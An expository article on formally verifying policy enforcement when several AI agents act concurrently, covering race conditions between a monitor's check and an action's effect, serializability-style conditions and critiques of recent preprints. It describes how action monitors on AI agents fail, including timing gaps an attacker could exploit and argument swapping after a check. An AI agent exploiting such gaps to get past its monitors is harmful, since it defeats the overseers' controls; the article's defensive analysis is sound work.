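# Formal verification of policy enforcement in concurrent AI agent systems

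## Agents, policies and interleavings

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish that a system behaves as its specification requires. Engineers have long applied it to processors, network protocols and databases. A newer application is AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies that run agents usually set rules for them, such as a spending limit or a ban on deleting certain data, and add software that checks each action against the rules before it happens. Correct checks are generally enough when only one agent acts at a time. But when several agents act on the same data at the same time, their actions can together break a rule even if each one passed a correct check, because of the order in which the checks and actions occurred. Verifying enforcement in this setting means showing that no possible order breaks the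 rule.

### Two agents and one account

Suppose a small company lets two agents, A and B, buy supplies from one account. The language model inside each agent can only produce text, so it cannot move money itself. Instead, it writes a request in an agreed format, such as an instruction to pay a supplier $60, which the surrounding software recognises and executes. This request is called a tool call. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on running several agents side by side, describes tool calls as the only channel through which an agent observes or changes anything outside its context (the running text that the model works from). This makes agents easier to control, because a program placed on the channel receives every request before it is executed.

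The company's policy is that the two agents together spend no more than $100. In general, a policy is a rule about which actions agents may take, which can depend on the state of the system or on earlier actions. The monitor is the program that decides whether a requested payment may go ahead. A payment's effect is the change it makes to the account when it goes through.

To apply the $100 limit, the monitor needs the total spent so far. That total is shared state because both agents' payments change it. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) distinguishes shared from unshared state by who can change it. A file or a database is shared, and so is an agent's mailbox, because other agents can write to it, but the text in an agent's own context is not. Some policies need no shared state. If the rule were "pay only the suppliers on this fixed list",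 the monitor could decide from the request alone. Ordering becomes a problem when the right decision depends on something another agent can change.

Real deployments can be far larger than this one. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a post titled *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a measure of how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Soni's Reuters report on the post, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, states that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform, and that a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions made that month. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an online monitor checks every action before execution, and a separate offline system analyses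 activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review.

These are the company's own figures, but they give a rough idea of how many actions can be in the channel at once. A billion decisions in a month is about 370 a second. If a check takes even one second, several hundred actions are waiting between request and effect at any given moment. The block rate is based on decisions about single actions, so it doesn't show whether actions that passed separately broke a shared limit together.

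### The six schedules

In the example of the company with two agents, suppose nothing has left the account yet and both agents ask for $60 at about the same time. The monitor checks each request by reading the total and approving the payment if the total plus $60 is at most $100. The software then spends the money by paying the supplier and adding $60 to the total. The check and the spend are separate steps, so the other agent's steps can fall between them.

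That makes four steps, and the only constraint is that each agent's check precedes its own spend. A schedule, or interleaving, is one order of the steps. Six schedules satisfy the constraint.

| | Order of steps | Total that each check reads | Money spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A checks, A spends, B checks, monitor refuses B | A: $0; B: $60 | $60 |
| 2 | A checks, B checks, A spends, B spends | A: $0; B: $0 | $120 |
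| 3 | A checks, B checks, B spends, A spends | A: $0; B: $0 | $120 |
| 4 | B checks, A checks, A spends, B spends | A: $0; B: $0 | $120 |
| 5 | B checks, A checks, B spends, A spends | A: $0; B: $0 | $120 |
| 6 | B checks, B spends, A checks, monitor refuses A | A: $60; B: $0 | $60 |

In schedules 1 and 6, one agent finishes before the other begins, and the monitor blocks the second agent because $60 plus $60 exceeds $100. In the other four schedules, both checks come before either spend, so the agents overspend.

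Every check in the table was correct when the monitor made it. In the four bad schedules, the total was $0 at both checks and a $60 payment was within the limit, so an auditor reading the monitor's log would find no wrong approval. The first payment to go through also complies with the policy, since the total is still $0. Only the second payment breaks the policy, because the other agent has changed the total since the monitor checked it.

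This fault is a race condition, meaning that it appears under some schedules but not others. More capable agents would not remove it, because neither A nor B can tell from its own context that the other has a payment on the way, and each payment would be allowed on its own. The enforcement software has to prevent the fault, for instance with a monitor that sets the $60 aside when it checks the payment (a reservation).

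### Why tests can pass

The six schedules are not equally likely, so the fault need not appear in two runs out of three even though four of the schedules cause it. If the gap between check and spend is the same for both agents, the company overspends exactly when the two checks are closer together than that gap. Suppose the gap is ten milliseconds and each agent makes its request at a random moment within the same hour. The chance of overspending is then about 1 in 180,000, so a thousand test runs would very probably all pass.

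Testers usually start agent A, wait for it to finish and then start agent B. This produces only schedule 1, so the test passes however often they repeat it. If the fault does appear in one run, it will most likely disappear when the tester repeats the test with slightly different timing. With more agents and steps, the number of schedules grows so fast that any feasible number of runs covers only a tiny fraction of them.

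A test can show that the limit held in the schedules that occurred during the test. Model checking uses a program to explore every state that a finite model can reach, so it can show that the limit holds under every schedule of that model, such as one with two agents and $100. A proof can show that the limit holds for any number of agents and any amount, provided that its assumptions are true of the real system.

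### Safety and liveness

There are two kinds of properties to check or prove. A safety property is a requirement that nothing forbidden ever happens. In the running example, the total must never exceed $100. A liveness property is a requirement that something eventually happens, for example that every request for money is eventually approved or refused.

Both properties are necessary, because a monitor can satisfy the safety property without being useful. A monitor that ignores every request keeps the total at $0 forever. So does one that lets an agent lock the account, then waits for that agent to unlock it after it has crashed. The liveness property is also fairly weak, since a monitor that refuses every request still answers it. A company that needs supplies would also require that if the agents ask for $60 and nobody has spent anything, some payment of $60 eventually goes through.

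A system breaks a safety property at a definite step. In schedule 2, that step is B's spend, which brings the total to $120. A log that ends there is complete evidence of the failure. No finite log can show that a system has broken a liveness property of this sort, because an agent that has waited an hour for an answer might still get one in the next minute. Engineers therefore often replace "eventually" with a deadline such as "within ten seconds", which turns the requirement into a safety property whose breach a log can show.

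All six schedules satisfy the liveness property as first stated, but four violate safety. This is typical of a monitor that checks and then acts without coordination. It returns decisions quickly, but some are out of date by the time they are used.

### What sets agents apart

The example so far does not depend on language models. Two bank clerks sharing one ledger could overspend in the same way, and database designers have worked on such faults for decades. But agents differ from ordinary concurrent programs in three ways that matter here.

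The most obvious is time. Yang and colleagues say that a model's inference, the computation that produces its next output, takes seconds to minutes, while a simple tool call takes milliseconds. That time passes between an agent's last read and its next action. Lyu and colleagues point out that a value stays unchanged in the agent's context once read, and the model treats it as current until it reads again or is notified of a change. If an agent looks up the remaining budget, thinks, and pays without checking again, the gap in the earlier calculation might grow from ten milliseconds to one minute. The chance of overspending would then rise from about 1 in 180,000 to about 1 in 30. A monitor that checks immediately before the payment keeps its own gap short, but the agent may still have decided to pay based on stale information.

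Agents also choose their actions as they go. With an ordinary program, an engineer can usually tell from the code roughly which records it will touch, and can therefore keep two programs apart. Agents are less predictable, and Lyu and colleagues note that they read very widely, searching entire code repositories or listing everything in a cluster. Engineers therefore often can't divide up in advance what each agent may write, and even where they can, it may not help.

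Lyu and colleagues measured a run in which two agents worked on a live cluster under Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image (the packaged version of a program), and agent A had to find and repair them all. Agent B had to prepare a canary, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of live traffic, for one of the same services. A listed the cluster's services and noted the three faults. At 4.5 seconds B read the service's image, still the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the canary from that image. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary stayed on the bad image.

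The bad result occurs only when the two agents' actions interleave. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied a repaired image. If B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it as a fourth fault. Strictly dividing write access between the agents would not have helped, because they never wrote to the same object. A changed existing services, and B created a new one.

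Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither agent made an error of reasoning. This is a little generous to A, whose closing check listed the new canary but which judged it to be outside the incident. Still, a system that relies on an agent taking a second, more suspicious look has no guarantee. In the same preprint, they report that agents without coordination passed only 13% of trials across ten workloads in which agents compete for the same objects. The figure indicates how poorly uncoordinated agents perform when they collide, but not how often they collide in practice.

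Because agents' behaviour is open-ended, nobody can derive a reliable list of an agent's future requests from its language model. The cautious approach to verification is to assume that an agent may request anything at any moment, and to base the guarantee on the monitor and the software around it.

The last difference is that many effects of agents are final. A database can hold a program's changes in a private buffer until it commits them, making them final and visible to others, and can discard them if something goes wrong before then. Agents often act on systems without such a buffer. Lyu and colleagues observe that a change to a live cluster has to run against the cluster to have any effect, and that the agent has to see that effect before it can continue. Some changes have an inverse, which their system records before each write so that it can restore the earlier configuration. Other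 actions, such as sending an email, an example from Yang and colleagues, have no inverse.

A payment falls somewhere in between. The company can ask the supplier for a refund, and if the supplier agrees, the total goes back to $60. But the total will have been $120 for a while, which still violates a policy that it must never exceed $100.

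## What it means for a policy to hold when agents run at the same time

The $100 limit applies to a total, so one number is enough to check whether a payment complies. Other rules depend on what happened earlier. If a company forbids external email after an agent has read a secret file, an email that was allowed before the agent read the file would violate the rule afterward. Such a rule needs a definition of "after", which is easy to give for one agent but hard for two.

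### Rules about sequences of events

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the standard account of which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a single program run. The monitor receives each relevant event before it happens and stops the program if the event would break the policy. It can use everything that has happened so far, but nothing about the future or about other runs. Schneider showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. Basin and colleagues (2012) break this down into two requirements. Compliance must depend only on the program's sequence of actions, and every beginning of a compliant sequence must itself comply, so no later action can repair a breach.

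The email rule meets both requirements. Schneider writes such a rule as an automaton, an abstract machine whose state records what matters about the past. The email rule needs two states, "clean" and "exposed". The agent may send email in the clean state, and reading the secret moves the automaton to the exposed state. The exposed state has no transition for sending email, so the monitor stops the agent if it asks to send one.

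*Science of Security Historical Perspective*, a set of slides on the field, lists almost the same rule among its enforceable examples. It also lists some that no such monitor can enforce. "Every request is serviced" is unenforceable because it is a liveness property. An average running time of three seconds is unenforceable because later runs can bring a bad average back down, and a ban on any correlation between two values is unenforceable because a correlation only shows up across many runs.

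Monitors for agents rarely stop the whole program. In the running example, the monitor refuses B's payment and B carries on with its work. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed monitors of this kind in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. Their automata can suppress an action without ending the program, or insert actions of their own, and can enforce every policy in Schneider's class and some outside it. For example, the rule that a log entry must follow every payment isn't a safety property, because a missing entry may still come later and so isn't yet a breach. A monitor that can insert actions enforces this rule by writing the entry itself.

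All of this assumes that the monitor receives one sequence of events and receives them in the order they happen, but with two agents, either assumption can fail.

### When one agent reads while another sends

Suppose a policy forbids any agent from sending email after the secret file has been read. Agent A requests the file at 0 milliseconds and receives the contents at 400. Agent B asks to send an email at 100 milliseconds, and the email leaves at 300. B broke the rule if the actions are ordered by request time, because the read came first, but complied if they are ordered by completion time, because the email came first. A log can't establish whether B complied, because the order of its entries depends on whether the logging software writes them at the request or at completion.

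It is also unclear whose reading counts. If the rule applies to each agent separately, B may send, because B has read nothing. This version is unambiguous, since each agent's own actions have a definite order. But A can pass the secret to B through a shared file, and B can then email it out. A global version, in which one agent's reading bars every agent from sending, closes that route. But it also stops all of the company's email after a single read, and whether B broke the rule depends on what happened within those 400 milliseconds. A compromise is to bar an agent from sending once the secret could have reached it, directly or through a message or file from an exposed agent. This is closest to what the company wants, but the monitor would have to follow every channel between agents.

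Researchers found the same problem in multithreaded programs, where several threads run at once and share memory. Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) studied monitor inlining for Java, which writes the monitor's code into the program itself. They want the resulting program to be secure (it never breaks the policy), transparent (runs that would have complied anyway proceed unchanged) and conservative (it gains no new behaviour). They show that no inliner for multithreaded Java can be both secure and transparent for every policy, but that an inliner can meet all three criteria for a broad class of policies.

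To enforce the global email rule, the inserted code keeps a shared flag that records whether any thread has read the secret. Before thread B sends an email, the code checks the flag and finds it clear. If the code then releases the flag, thread A can read the secret before B's email leaves, and the program isn't secure. If the code holds the flag until the email has left, A has to wait to read the secret. This delay interferes with a run that might have complied, and if B's send can't finish until A does something that comes after its read, the program hangs.

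In *Security monitor inlining and certification for multithreaded Java*, Dam, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) define a class of race-free policies and prove that any inlining of a policy outside the class is either insecure or not transparent. For policies inside the class, they construct an inliner that is secure, conservative and transparent. Roughly, a policy is race-free if its verdict doesn't depend on an order of events that the inserted code can't control. The per-agent email rule is race-free because each thread's own events have a fixed order.

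The $100 limit also appears to qualify, since two $60 payments break it in either order. The code can keep its own running count and add each payment to it before the payment starts, and it needs to lock only the count during the update. So the limit is enforceable, and the overspending in the six schedules came from a badly built monitor.

The theorem is also less discouraging for agents than for Java programs. A monitor on the tool channel is outside the agents and can make one of them wait. This gives up transparency in Dam and colleagues' sense, but most companies would accept a 300-millisecond delay to an agent that takes a minute to think. The remaining danger is circular waiting, in which two agents wait for each other and neither can continue.

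### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, apply the idea of policies about sequences to agents. Their preprint is conceptual and reports no experiments. In it, a policy *j* is a function

π_j(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P is the path of steps that it has completed, s\* is the step that it proposes to take next, and Σ is a state that all agents share. The output is the probability that taking the step would break the policy, which for a hard rule is 0 or 1. Ordinary access control gives each agent a fixed list of permitted actions, so it is the special case that ignores P and Σ. It can't express the email rule. An agent with permission to read the database and permission to send email has everything it needs to leak data, and access control has no record of which it did first.

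Kaptein and colleagues point out that a policy rarely needs the whole path an agent has taken. The monitor can usually keep just a few values and update them at each step, such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far. For a single agent, this is close to Schneider's automaton, with these values as its state.

Each path belongs to one agent, so a check on B can take account of A's read only if Σ records it. In the concrete version that Kaptein and colleagues describe, the monitor updates Σ when a step completes. A's read completes at 400 milliseconds, so a check on B's email at 100 milliseconds can't take it into account.

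Kaptein and colleagues also require policies to be deterministic, so that an auditor can recompute any decision from the recorded inputs. Determinism doesn't help with schedule 2, because an auditor who recomputed the two approvals would get two approvals again.

Their reference implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company with which Kaptein and Khan are affiliated. It keeps Σ eventually consistent, meaning that parts of the system may disagree about Σ for a while before they converge. They accept that the implementation may therefore miss violations when many agents act at once, and say that the most sensitive rules may need strict consistency. But the function π_j takes Σ as given, so it doesn't specify how recent Σ must be for a decision to be correct.

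### Conditions on state and order

The most direct definition requires each action to be admissible in the state in which it takes effect. Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, a single-author preprint, defines a predicate Adm(s, a), which is true if action a is admissible in state s. A system preserves admissibility if Adm(s, a) is true for every agent action a that occurs in a state s, in every possible schedule. For the shared account, Adm(s, pay x) is true if the total in s plus x is at most $100. In schedule 2, B's payment takes effect when the total is already $60, so the schedule violates the condition regardless of what the monitor read earlier. Fernandez also argues that a monitor with separate check and effect steps can't guarantee this condition if other processes can act between them.

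Rules about sequences fit the same definition once the state includes the automaton's state. The email rule then has a clear verdict if the company defines when each action commits. A sensible choice for a read is when the contents reach the agent, because the agent can't leak them earlier. B's email left at 300 milliseconds, before the contents reached A, so it complied. The monitor must still ensure that no secret reaches anyone between its check of an email and the email's departure.

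Databases use conditions that don't mention any policy. They group reads and writes into transactions, and for agents the natural transaction is everything from the agent's first read to its effect. A schedule is serializable if its committed transactions could run one at a time, in some order, and still read the same values and leave the same final state. Schedules 2 to 5 are not serializable because both agents read $0, and in any serial order the later one would have read $60.

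Serializability preserves every rule that each transaction preserves when it runs alone. If the rule holds at the start, it holds after the first transaction in the serial order, then after the second, and so on to the last. The rule doesn't have to be declared to the database. However, the serial order can differ from the order in which the transactions ran in real time. Strict serializability also requires that if one transaction commits before another begins, it comes first in the serial order.

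Linearizability applies a similar idea to single operations on a shared object. Each operation must appear to happen at one instant between its start and its end, and the results must match those the object would give if the operations happened one by one at those instants. Its effect depends on what counts as an operation. If "read the total" and "add $60" are separate operations, all six schedules are still possible even if each operation is linearizable. If "pay $60 if the total allows it" is one operation, only the outcomes of schedules 1 and 6 remain.

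Snapshot isolation is weaker than serializability, but many databases offer it because readers don't have to wait for writers. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data that was committed when the transaction began. It can commit only if no other transaction has since committed a change to an item it also writes. This protects the account if both agents update one stored total, because the second commit fails. But if each agent adds its own payment record and the monitor sums the records, the agents write different items and both payments go through.

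Bounded staleness only limits how old the values a transaction reads can be. For example, it may require every value to have been current at some moment in the last five seconds. Two agents that share a budget can both meet that requirement, read that $0 has been spent, and together overspend.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a company keeps two backups of its customer data and requires at least one to stay switched on. Two agents check the backups at the same time and see that both are on. Agent A then switches off the first and agent B switches off the second, each expecting the other backup to stay on. Under snapshot isolation, both transactions commit because they wrote to different items, and the company is left with no backup switched on. Database engineers call this fault write skew.

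Serializability prevents both backups from being switched off, because the later transaction in any serial order would read that the other backup was already off. Admissibility at commit also prevents this, because only one backup is on when the later action would take effect. Linearizability helps only if "switch this backup off if the other is on" is a single operation on the pair. Separate linearizable reads and writes for each backup still allow the fault, as does bounded staleness with any bound longer than the gap between the two actions.

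The canary incident that Lyu and colleagues measured is similar. The agents wrote to different objects, and no serial order could have produced what both had read. Serializability would therefore have prevented the incident even though nobody had written a policy against it.

Serializability can allow payments that an administrator would reasonably expect a revocation to prevent. For example, an administrator withdraws agent A's permission to make payments, and the system confirms the withdrawal at noon. One second later, a payment by A takes effect. A's transaction read the permission while it was still valid and wrote only a payment. Serializability allows this because running the payment first and the revocation second gives the same reads and the same final state. It would even allow a payment that A first requested after noon, if A's transaction read the permission from an out-of-date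 copy.

Strict serializability and linearizability prevent the payment that A requested after noon. The revocation had finished before that payment began, so it must come first in the order, and the payment's transaction would have had to read "revoked". But they don't prevent a payment that began before noon and took effect afterwards. That payment overlaps with the revocation, so it may still be ordered first. The overlap might last milliseconds for an ordinary database transaction, but it can last minutes if the transaction includes an agent's thinking.

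A system can guarantee that nothing takes effect after a confirmed revocation only if every action is admissible when it commits, judged against a state that includes the permission. An order that respects real time is not enough. In practice, either a payment must fail at its last step if its permission has been revoked, or the system must wait for payments already under way to finish before it confirms the revocation.

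Conditions can also be too strict and reject runs that comply with the policy. Suppose A and B both read a total of $0, then A pays $10 and B pays $60. B acted on a stale figure, but the new total of $70 is within the limit. Admissibility at commit allows B's payment. Serializability does not, because neither serial order lets both agents read $0, and snapshot isolation also rejects it if both agents update the stored total. B then has to start again, which for an agent can mean another minute of inference. A linearizable "pay if the total allows it" operation accepts both payments, because it returns only yes or no, and the answer is yes in either order.

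B may still have made a worse decision than it would have with current information. Perhaps it chose the $60 item because it believed $100 was left, and would have picked something cheaper if it had known only $90 was left. The spending limit does not rule this out.

### Cognitive serializability

*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026, preprint) proposes a condition that covers the basis of a decision as well as its effect. Its example is a purchasing agent that reads stock levels, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval before it places an order. Any of the four can change while the agent is thinking, and only the stock levels are certain to be in the company's database. The issuer can also withdraw the certificate without changing the file, so checking that the file is unchanged doesn't show that the certificate is still valid. He and Yu require one check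 that the file is unchanged and another that the certificate is valid.

A history satisfies strict cognitive serializability if its committed transactions have a serial order and each transaction has a moment when three things are true at once. Every value the language model received is unchanged, the policy in force is identical to the one the model worked under, and the permissions and other outside conditions the action needs are in place. Those permissions and conditions must also stay in place until the commit is durable, meaning that the database has stored it to the standard the company specified.

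He and Yu prove that if everything the agent relied on is in one local database and no outside authorization is necessary, the core of the check reduces to confirming that nothing the transaction read has changed and then applying its writes in one step. Database researchers have known this form of validation for decades. The new condition also covers evidence, policies and permissions that the database doesn't control. Someone has to hold these fixed until the commit. For instance, the certificate's issuer might have to promise not to withdraw it until the order is final, which is a demanding commitment for an outside party.

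"Strict" here does not refer to strict serializability, and He and Yu don't require unrelated transactions to take effect in real-time order. They still handle revocation correctly, because the permission must be in place when the payment becomes durable, even if the payment began before the revocation.

The guarantee covers only the inputs that reach the model through trusted software, not what the model learned in training. If the software fails to record an input that the action depends on, the system may commit the action without detecting that the input has changed. Recording more than necessary is safe but leads to needless refusals, which could be a problem for agents that search whole code repositories before they act. He and Yu tested a prototype with simulated purchasing agents. When they changed the inputs of 20% of transactions, the strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions,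 so it refused essentially every one whose inputs had changed.

They therefore define a weaker condition, effect-compatible cognitive admission. It allows the inputs to change as long as a check the company registered in advance accepts the action. The check applies the current policy to all the current values together, while the system holds those values fixed. This version committed 92.8% in the same test. The condition is essentially admissibility at commit, with outside evidence and permissions included in the state.

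The check has to evaluate the values together because changes that are harmless separately can break the policy when combined. Suppose an agent tries to order 60 units when the company's exposure is 20 and the cap is 100. If the exposure rises to 35, the order still fits, with a total of 95. If the cap instead falls to 80, the order also fits, with a total of exactly 80. If both changes happen, the total is 95 and exceeds the cap of 80.

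He and Yu's version of this example contains an error. They raise the exposure to 45 and say the order would still be valid if nothing else changed, but 60 plus 45 is 105, which exceeds even the original cap. They correctly say that the order fails under a cap of 80, but their test results list it as one that the weaker version correctly accepted in every run. Either the prototype accepted an invalid order or the results misdescribe the test. Their claim that no invalid action got through needs independent confirmation, at least for the weaker version.

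The comparison with an ordinary database is also less informative than it looks. PostgreSQL at its serializable setting allowed anomalies in five of seven core test cases, but that configuration had no checks on outside evidence, policy or authority, so the test's design guaranteed most of those failures.

Admissibility at commit is the condition to prove when deciding whether a policy holds. Strict cognitive serializability is useful when a company also wants to be sure that the agent's reasons were still valid. The table compares the conditions on the three cases, splitting revocation by when the action began. The action in the last column is harmless, so preventing it is a drawback.

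| Condition | Both backups switched off | Action begun after a revocation | Action begun before a revocation, effect after it | Stale read, limit still respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility at commit | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Allows |
| Serializability | Prevents | Allows | Allows | Prevents |
| Strict serializability | Prevents | Prevents | Allows | Prevents |
| Linearizability, check and effect as one operation | Prevents | Prevents | Allows | Allows |
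| Linearizability, separate reads and writes | Allows | Prevents | Allows | Allows |
| Snapshot isolation | Allows | Prevents | Allows | Prevents if both agents update one stored total |
| Bounded staleness | Allows | Allows within the bound | Allows | Allows within the bound |
| Strict cognitive serializability | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Effect-compatible cognitive admission | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents | Allows |

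## The gap between checking an action and executing it

Security researchers call the gap between check and effect a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and they studied it long before AI agents existed.

Bishop and Dilger (1996) analysed one form of this gap in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*. Before a privileged Unix program writes to a file for an ordinary user, it checks that the user may write to the file with that name, then opens the file using the same name. Between the two steps, the user can make the name point to another file, such as the system's list of accounts, and the program writes to that file instead.

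*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) describes a related weakness in monitors. A system call wrapper intercepts a program's requests to the operating system and checks their arguments. If the program can still change the memory holding those arguments, a second thread can replace them after the wrapper's check but before the operating system reads them, so the system executes a different request from the one the wrapper approved.

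Both attacks need someone to swap the file or the request. Agents can exceed the $100 limit without an attacker, because the total can change after the monitor approves a request, even though the request itself stays the same.

### The argument, premise by premise

Fernandez sets out to prove that every monitor with separate check and effect steps has this weakness. He models execution as a labelled transition system, with a set of states, a set of actions, and a relation listing the state changes each action can cause. The monitor applies to agent actions but not to environment actions, such as changes made by outside processes.

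Two functions describe enforcement. The decision function D(s, a) returns ALLOW, REFUSE or ESCALATE for action a in state s, where ESCALATE passes the request to a supervisor. The transition function T(s, a) gives the state that results from executing a in s. Fernandez requires D to return ALLOW only if a is admissible in s, and REFUSE only if it is not. Each of these decisions is therefore correct for the state in which the action is checked, so any failure must come from the state changing before the action is executed.

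In a split system, the decision and the execution are separate transitions, and environment actions can occur between them. In an atomic system, a single transition produces both the decision and the new state. The argument has five premises:

1. In some state s, some agent action a is admissible and D allows it.
2. From some state s, some environment action e leads to a state s′ in which some agent action a is inadmissible.
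3. The monitor can't prevent, delay or reorder environment actions.
4. In a split system, environment actions can occur at any point between the decision and the execution.
5. D sees the state at the time of the decision and can't predict later changes.

Fernandez illustrates the failure with file locks. The state records which files are locked and how much of a storage quota is in use. An agent may write to file f if f is unlocked and some quota remains. Locking f is an environment action. The violation takes three steps:

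1. File f is unlocked when the agent asks to write to it. D returns ALLOW, and the monitor records the decision.
2. Another process locks f.
3. The recorded decision triggers the write, although f is now locked.

In symbols, where s_D is the state s with the decision recorded, the trace is

s —dec(a)→ s_D —e→ s′ —exec(a)→ T(s′, a)

with Adm(s, a) true and Adm(s′, a) false. An atomic system has no such trace. If the write comes before the lock, the file is unlocked and the write is admissible. If the lock comes first, the system evaluates the request in the locked state and doesn't allow it.

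The theorem states that under these premises every split system has a trace in which an inadmissible action executes, while no atomic system has one.

### Repairing the proof

The proof takes a state s and an action a from premise 1. It then applies premise 2 as though it were about the same s and a, but the two premises can be true of different actions.

Suppose agents may always read a price list and may never delete the company's ledger, and the only environment action is the tick of a clock. Reading satisfies Premise 1, and deleting satisfies Premise 2 because it is inadmissible after a tick, just as it was before. But a split monitor allows every read and refuses every deletion, so it makes no mistakes and the theorem as written is false.

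A single assumption can replace the first two premises:

*There is a state s that the system can reach, an action a, and a sequence of environment actions leading from s to a state s′, such that D(s, a) = ALLOW and Adm(s′, a) is false.*

The file-lock example satisfies this, and the three-step trace then proves the theorem. The words "can reach" matter for real systems, which start from a particular state, whereas a trace in Fernandez's model can start from any state.

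The repair also implies that a split system preserves admissibility exactly when no possible change between approval and execution can make an approved action inadmissible. If no such change is possible, every execution is admissible, and if one is possible, the three-step trace is a violation. Checking a supplier against a list that never changes is therefore safe, as is checking that an invoice has arrived, because that can't later become false.

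Fernandez lets only environment actions fall in the gap and defines them as outside the monitor's control, but in the spending example both agents' payments go through the same monitor. His own example blurs this distinction by treating another agent's lock as an environment action. The theorem covers the account if other agents' approved effects can also fall in the gap. Schedule 2 is then an instance of the three-step trace, with A's payment replacing the lock.

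A monitor can delay agent B but not an outside certificate issuer. Read literally, Premise 3 excludes even locks, because a lock works by delaying other processes. The premise suits changes from outside the company better than changes made by the company's own agents.

### How much of this is new

Half of the theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Fernandez defines an atomic system as one in which nothing can come between the decision and the transition, and he assumes that the decision is correct for the state it is based on. An inadmissible action therefore can't execute. He acknowledges that the combined function has the same inputs and outputs as D and T together and differs only in being indivisible.

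The same problem affects his stronger claim that no construction can make a split system safe without introducing an atomic boundary. Fernandez calls a system "effectively atomic" if its state can't change between decision and execution. Any split system an engineer repairs by preventing such changes would count as atomic, which makes the claim true by definition.

This leaves out reservations, which can keep a payment admissible even though the check and the payment are separate steps. The monitor checks A's request and sets aside $60 in one step, and the payment goes out later. Other agents can act in the meantime, even on the same account, but they can't use A's $60. Fernandez could fairly reply that the check and the reservation must still happen in one atomic step, but the reservation is an entry in the company's own records, which is much easier to control than the payment.

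The rest of the theorem restates the time-of-check flaw in general notation. Fernandez presents his work as extending research on that flaw in three ways: it covers the whole state that a policy depends on, adds escalation, and describes the systems that are immune. Most of the practical value is in the first, because an engineer can list everything a policy depends on and then ask what could change each item between the decision and the effect.

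### Locks, transactions and late checks

Fernandez argues that the locks and transactions programmers already have are ways to build an atomic boundary, not alternatives to one. If the monitor takes a lock before the check and releases it after the effect, nothing can interfere as long as every process that can change the relevant state also acquires that lock. A nightly billing job that doesn't acquire it can still change the total between the check and the effect.

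Putting the decision and the execution inside one database transaction satisfies his definition only if the transaction is serializable and covers everything the policy reads and the action changes. He argues that a single transaction is enough, but the case of the two backups showed that it isn't under snapshot isolation. A policy engine that reads its own copy of the data is outside the transaction, and so is a payment that a bank executes.

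Fernandez makes a similar point about two-phase commit, a protocol that makes several databases commit together or not at all. It can guarantee that every part of a payment is recorded, but if the policy check came earlier, the total it relied on may have changed since. Linearizable storage doesn't help either if the check and the write remain separate operations.

Another common suggestion is to check again immediately before execution. The second check and the execution are still two steps, so this shortens the gap without closing it. For two requests at random moments, a gap one tenth as long makes overspending about ten times less likely. The same applies to giving the monitor a faster source of current data. Fernandez accepts that split systems can provide this kind of probabilistic assurance. It may be enough when the worst outcome is a refund request. But the estimate for random requests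 doesn't apply to an attacker who can choose the timing and try repeatedly.

Finally, the gap may be harmless because nothing else is running. Fernandez excludes such sequential systems from the theorem. A company that relies on this exception also has to consider administrators, scheduled jobs and employees with a company card, since they can all change the account while a single agent is working.

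### When a person has to approve

Escalation makes the gap much longer. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve payments above $50, and the manager takes half an hour to review each request. A and B each ask for $60 at a random moment within the same hour. If the manager sees the total as it was when each request was made, and each payment goes out on approval without another check, the chance of overspending is three in four.

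In Fernandez's model, the system stores an escalated request together with the state in which the agent made it. If the supervisor later allows the action, it takes effect in the current state, which may differ from the stored one, so the original evaluation is no longer sufficient. He concludes that escalation preserves the guarantee if and only if the system, in one indivisible step, evaluates admissibility in the current state and applies the action. The "only if" part needs the same correction as the main theorem, because a change during the gap matters only if it can make the action inadmissible.

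The manager's approval can't be part of an indivisible step, because the account can change while the manager reads the screen and decides. Software can enforce the $100 limit by rechecking the total and making the payment in one step, but it can't repeat the manager's judgement that a new supplier looks trustworthy. Fernandez reserves ESCALATE for cases like this, in which the monitor can't settle admissibility itself. A company can deal with this by recording what the approval covers, such as a named supplier, a maximum price and an expiry time, and having the software check those conditions again when it pays.

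*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a control layer for agents that handles approval in a similar way. Its monitor returns PERMIT, DEFER or DENY. When a manager approves a deferred action, the system adds the approval to its state and evaluates the action again. If A has spent $60 while B's request was waiting, the second evaluation can refuse B's request even though the manager approved it.

A second evaluation removes the long gap but leaves a shorter one after it. PERMIT produces a signed digital permission tied to a hash (a short fingerprint) of the requested action. The permission can also have an expiry time and be limited to one use. The software that carries out the action must check the permission first. Fatmi claims that this design avoids time-of-check ambiguity.

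Fatmi's mechanism protects against the kind of substitution Watson described, because an agent can't obtain permission for one request and use it for another. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to do so failed. The mechanism gives less protection against a change in the account. The evaluation has no side effects, and Fatmi's implementation notes place any accounting after PERMIT, so two $60 payments can both receive valid artifacts while the total is still $0.

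Fatmi also sent a million copies of one request through 64 concurrent workers and found no double execution. That result is useful for retries, but it doesn't apply to the payments by A and B. The system recognises duplicates by the hash, which includes the agent's identity, so it treats the two payments as different actions.

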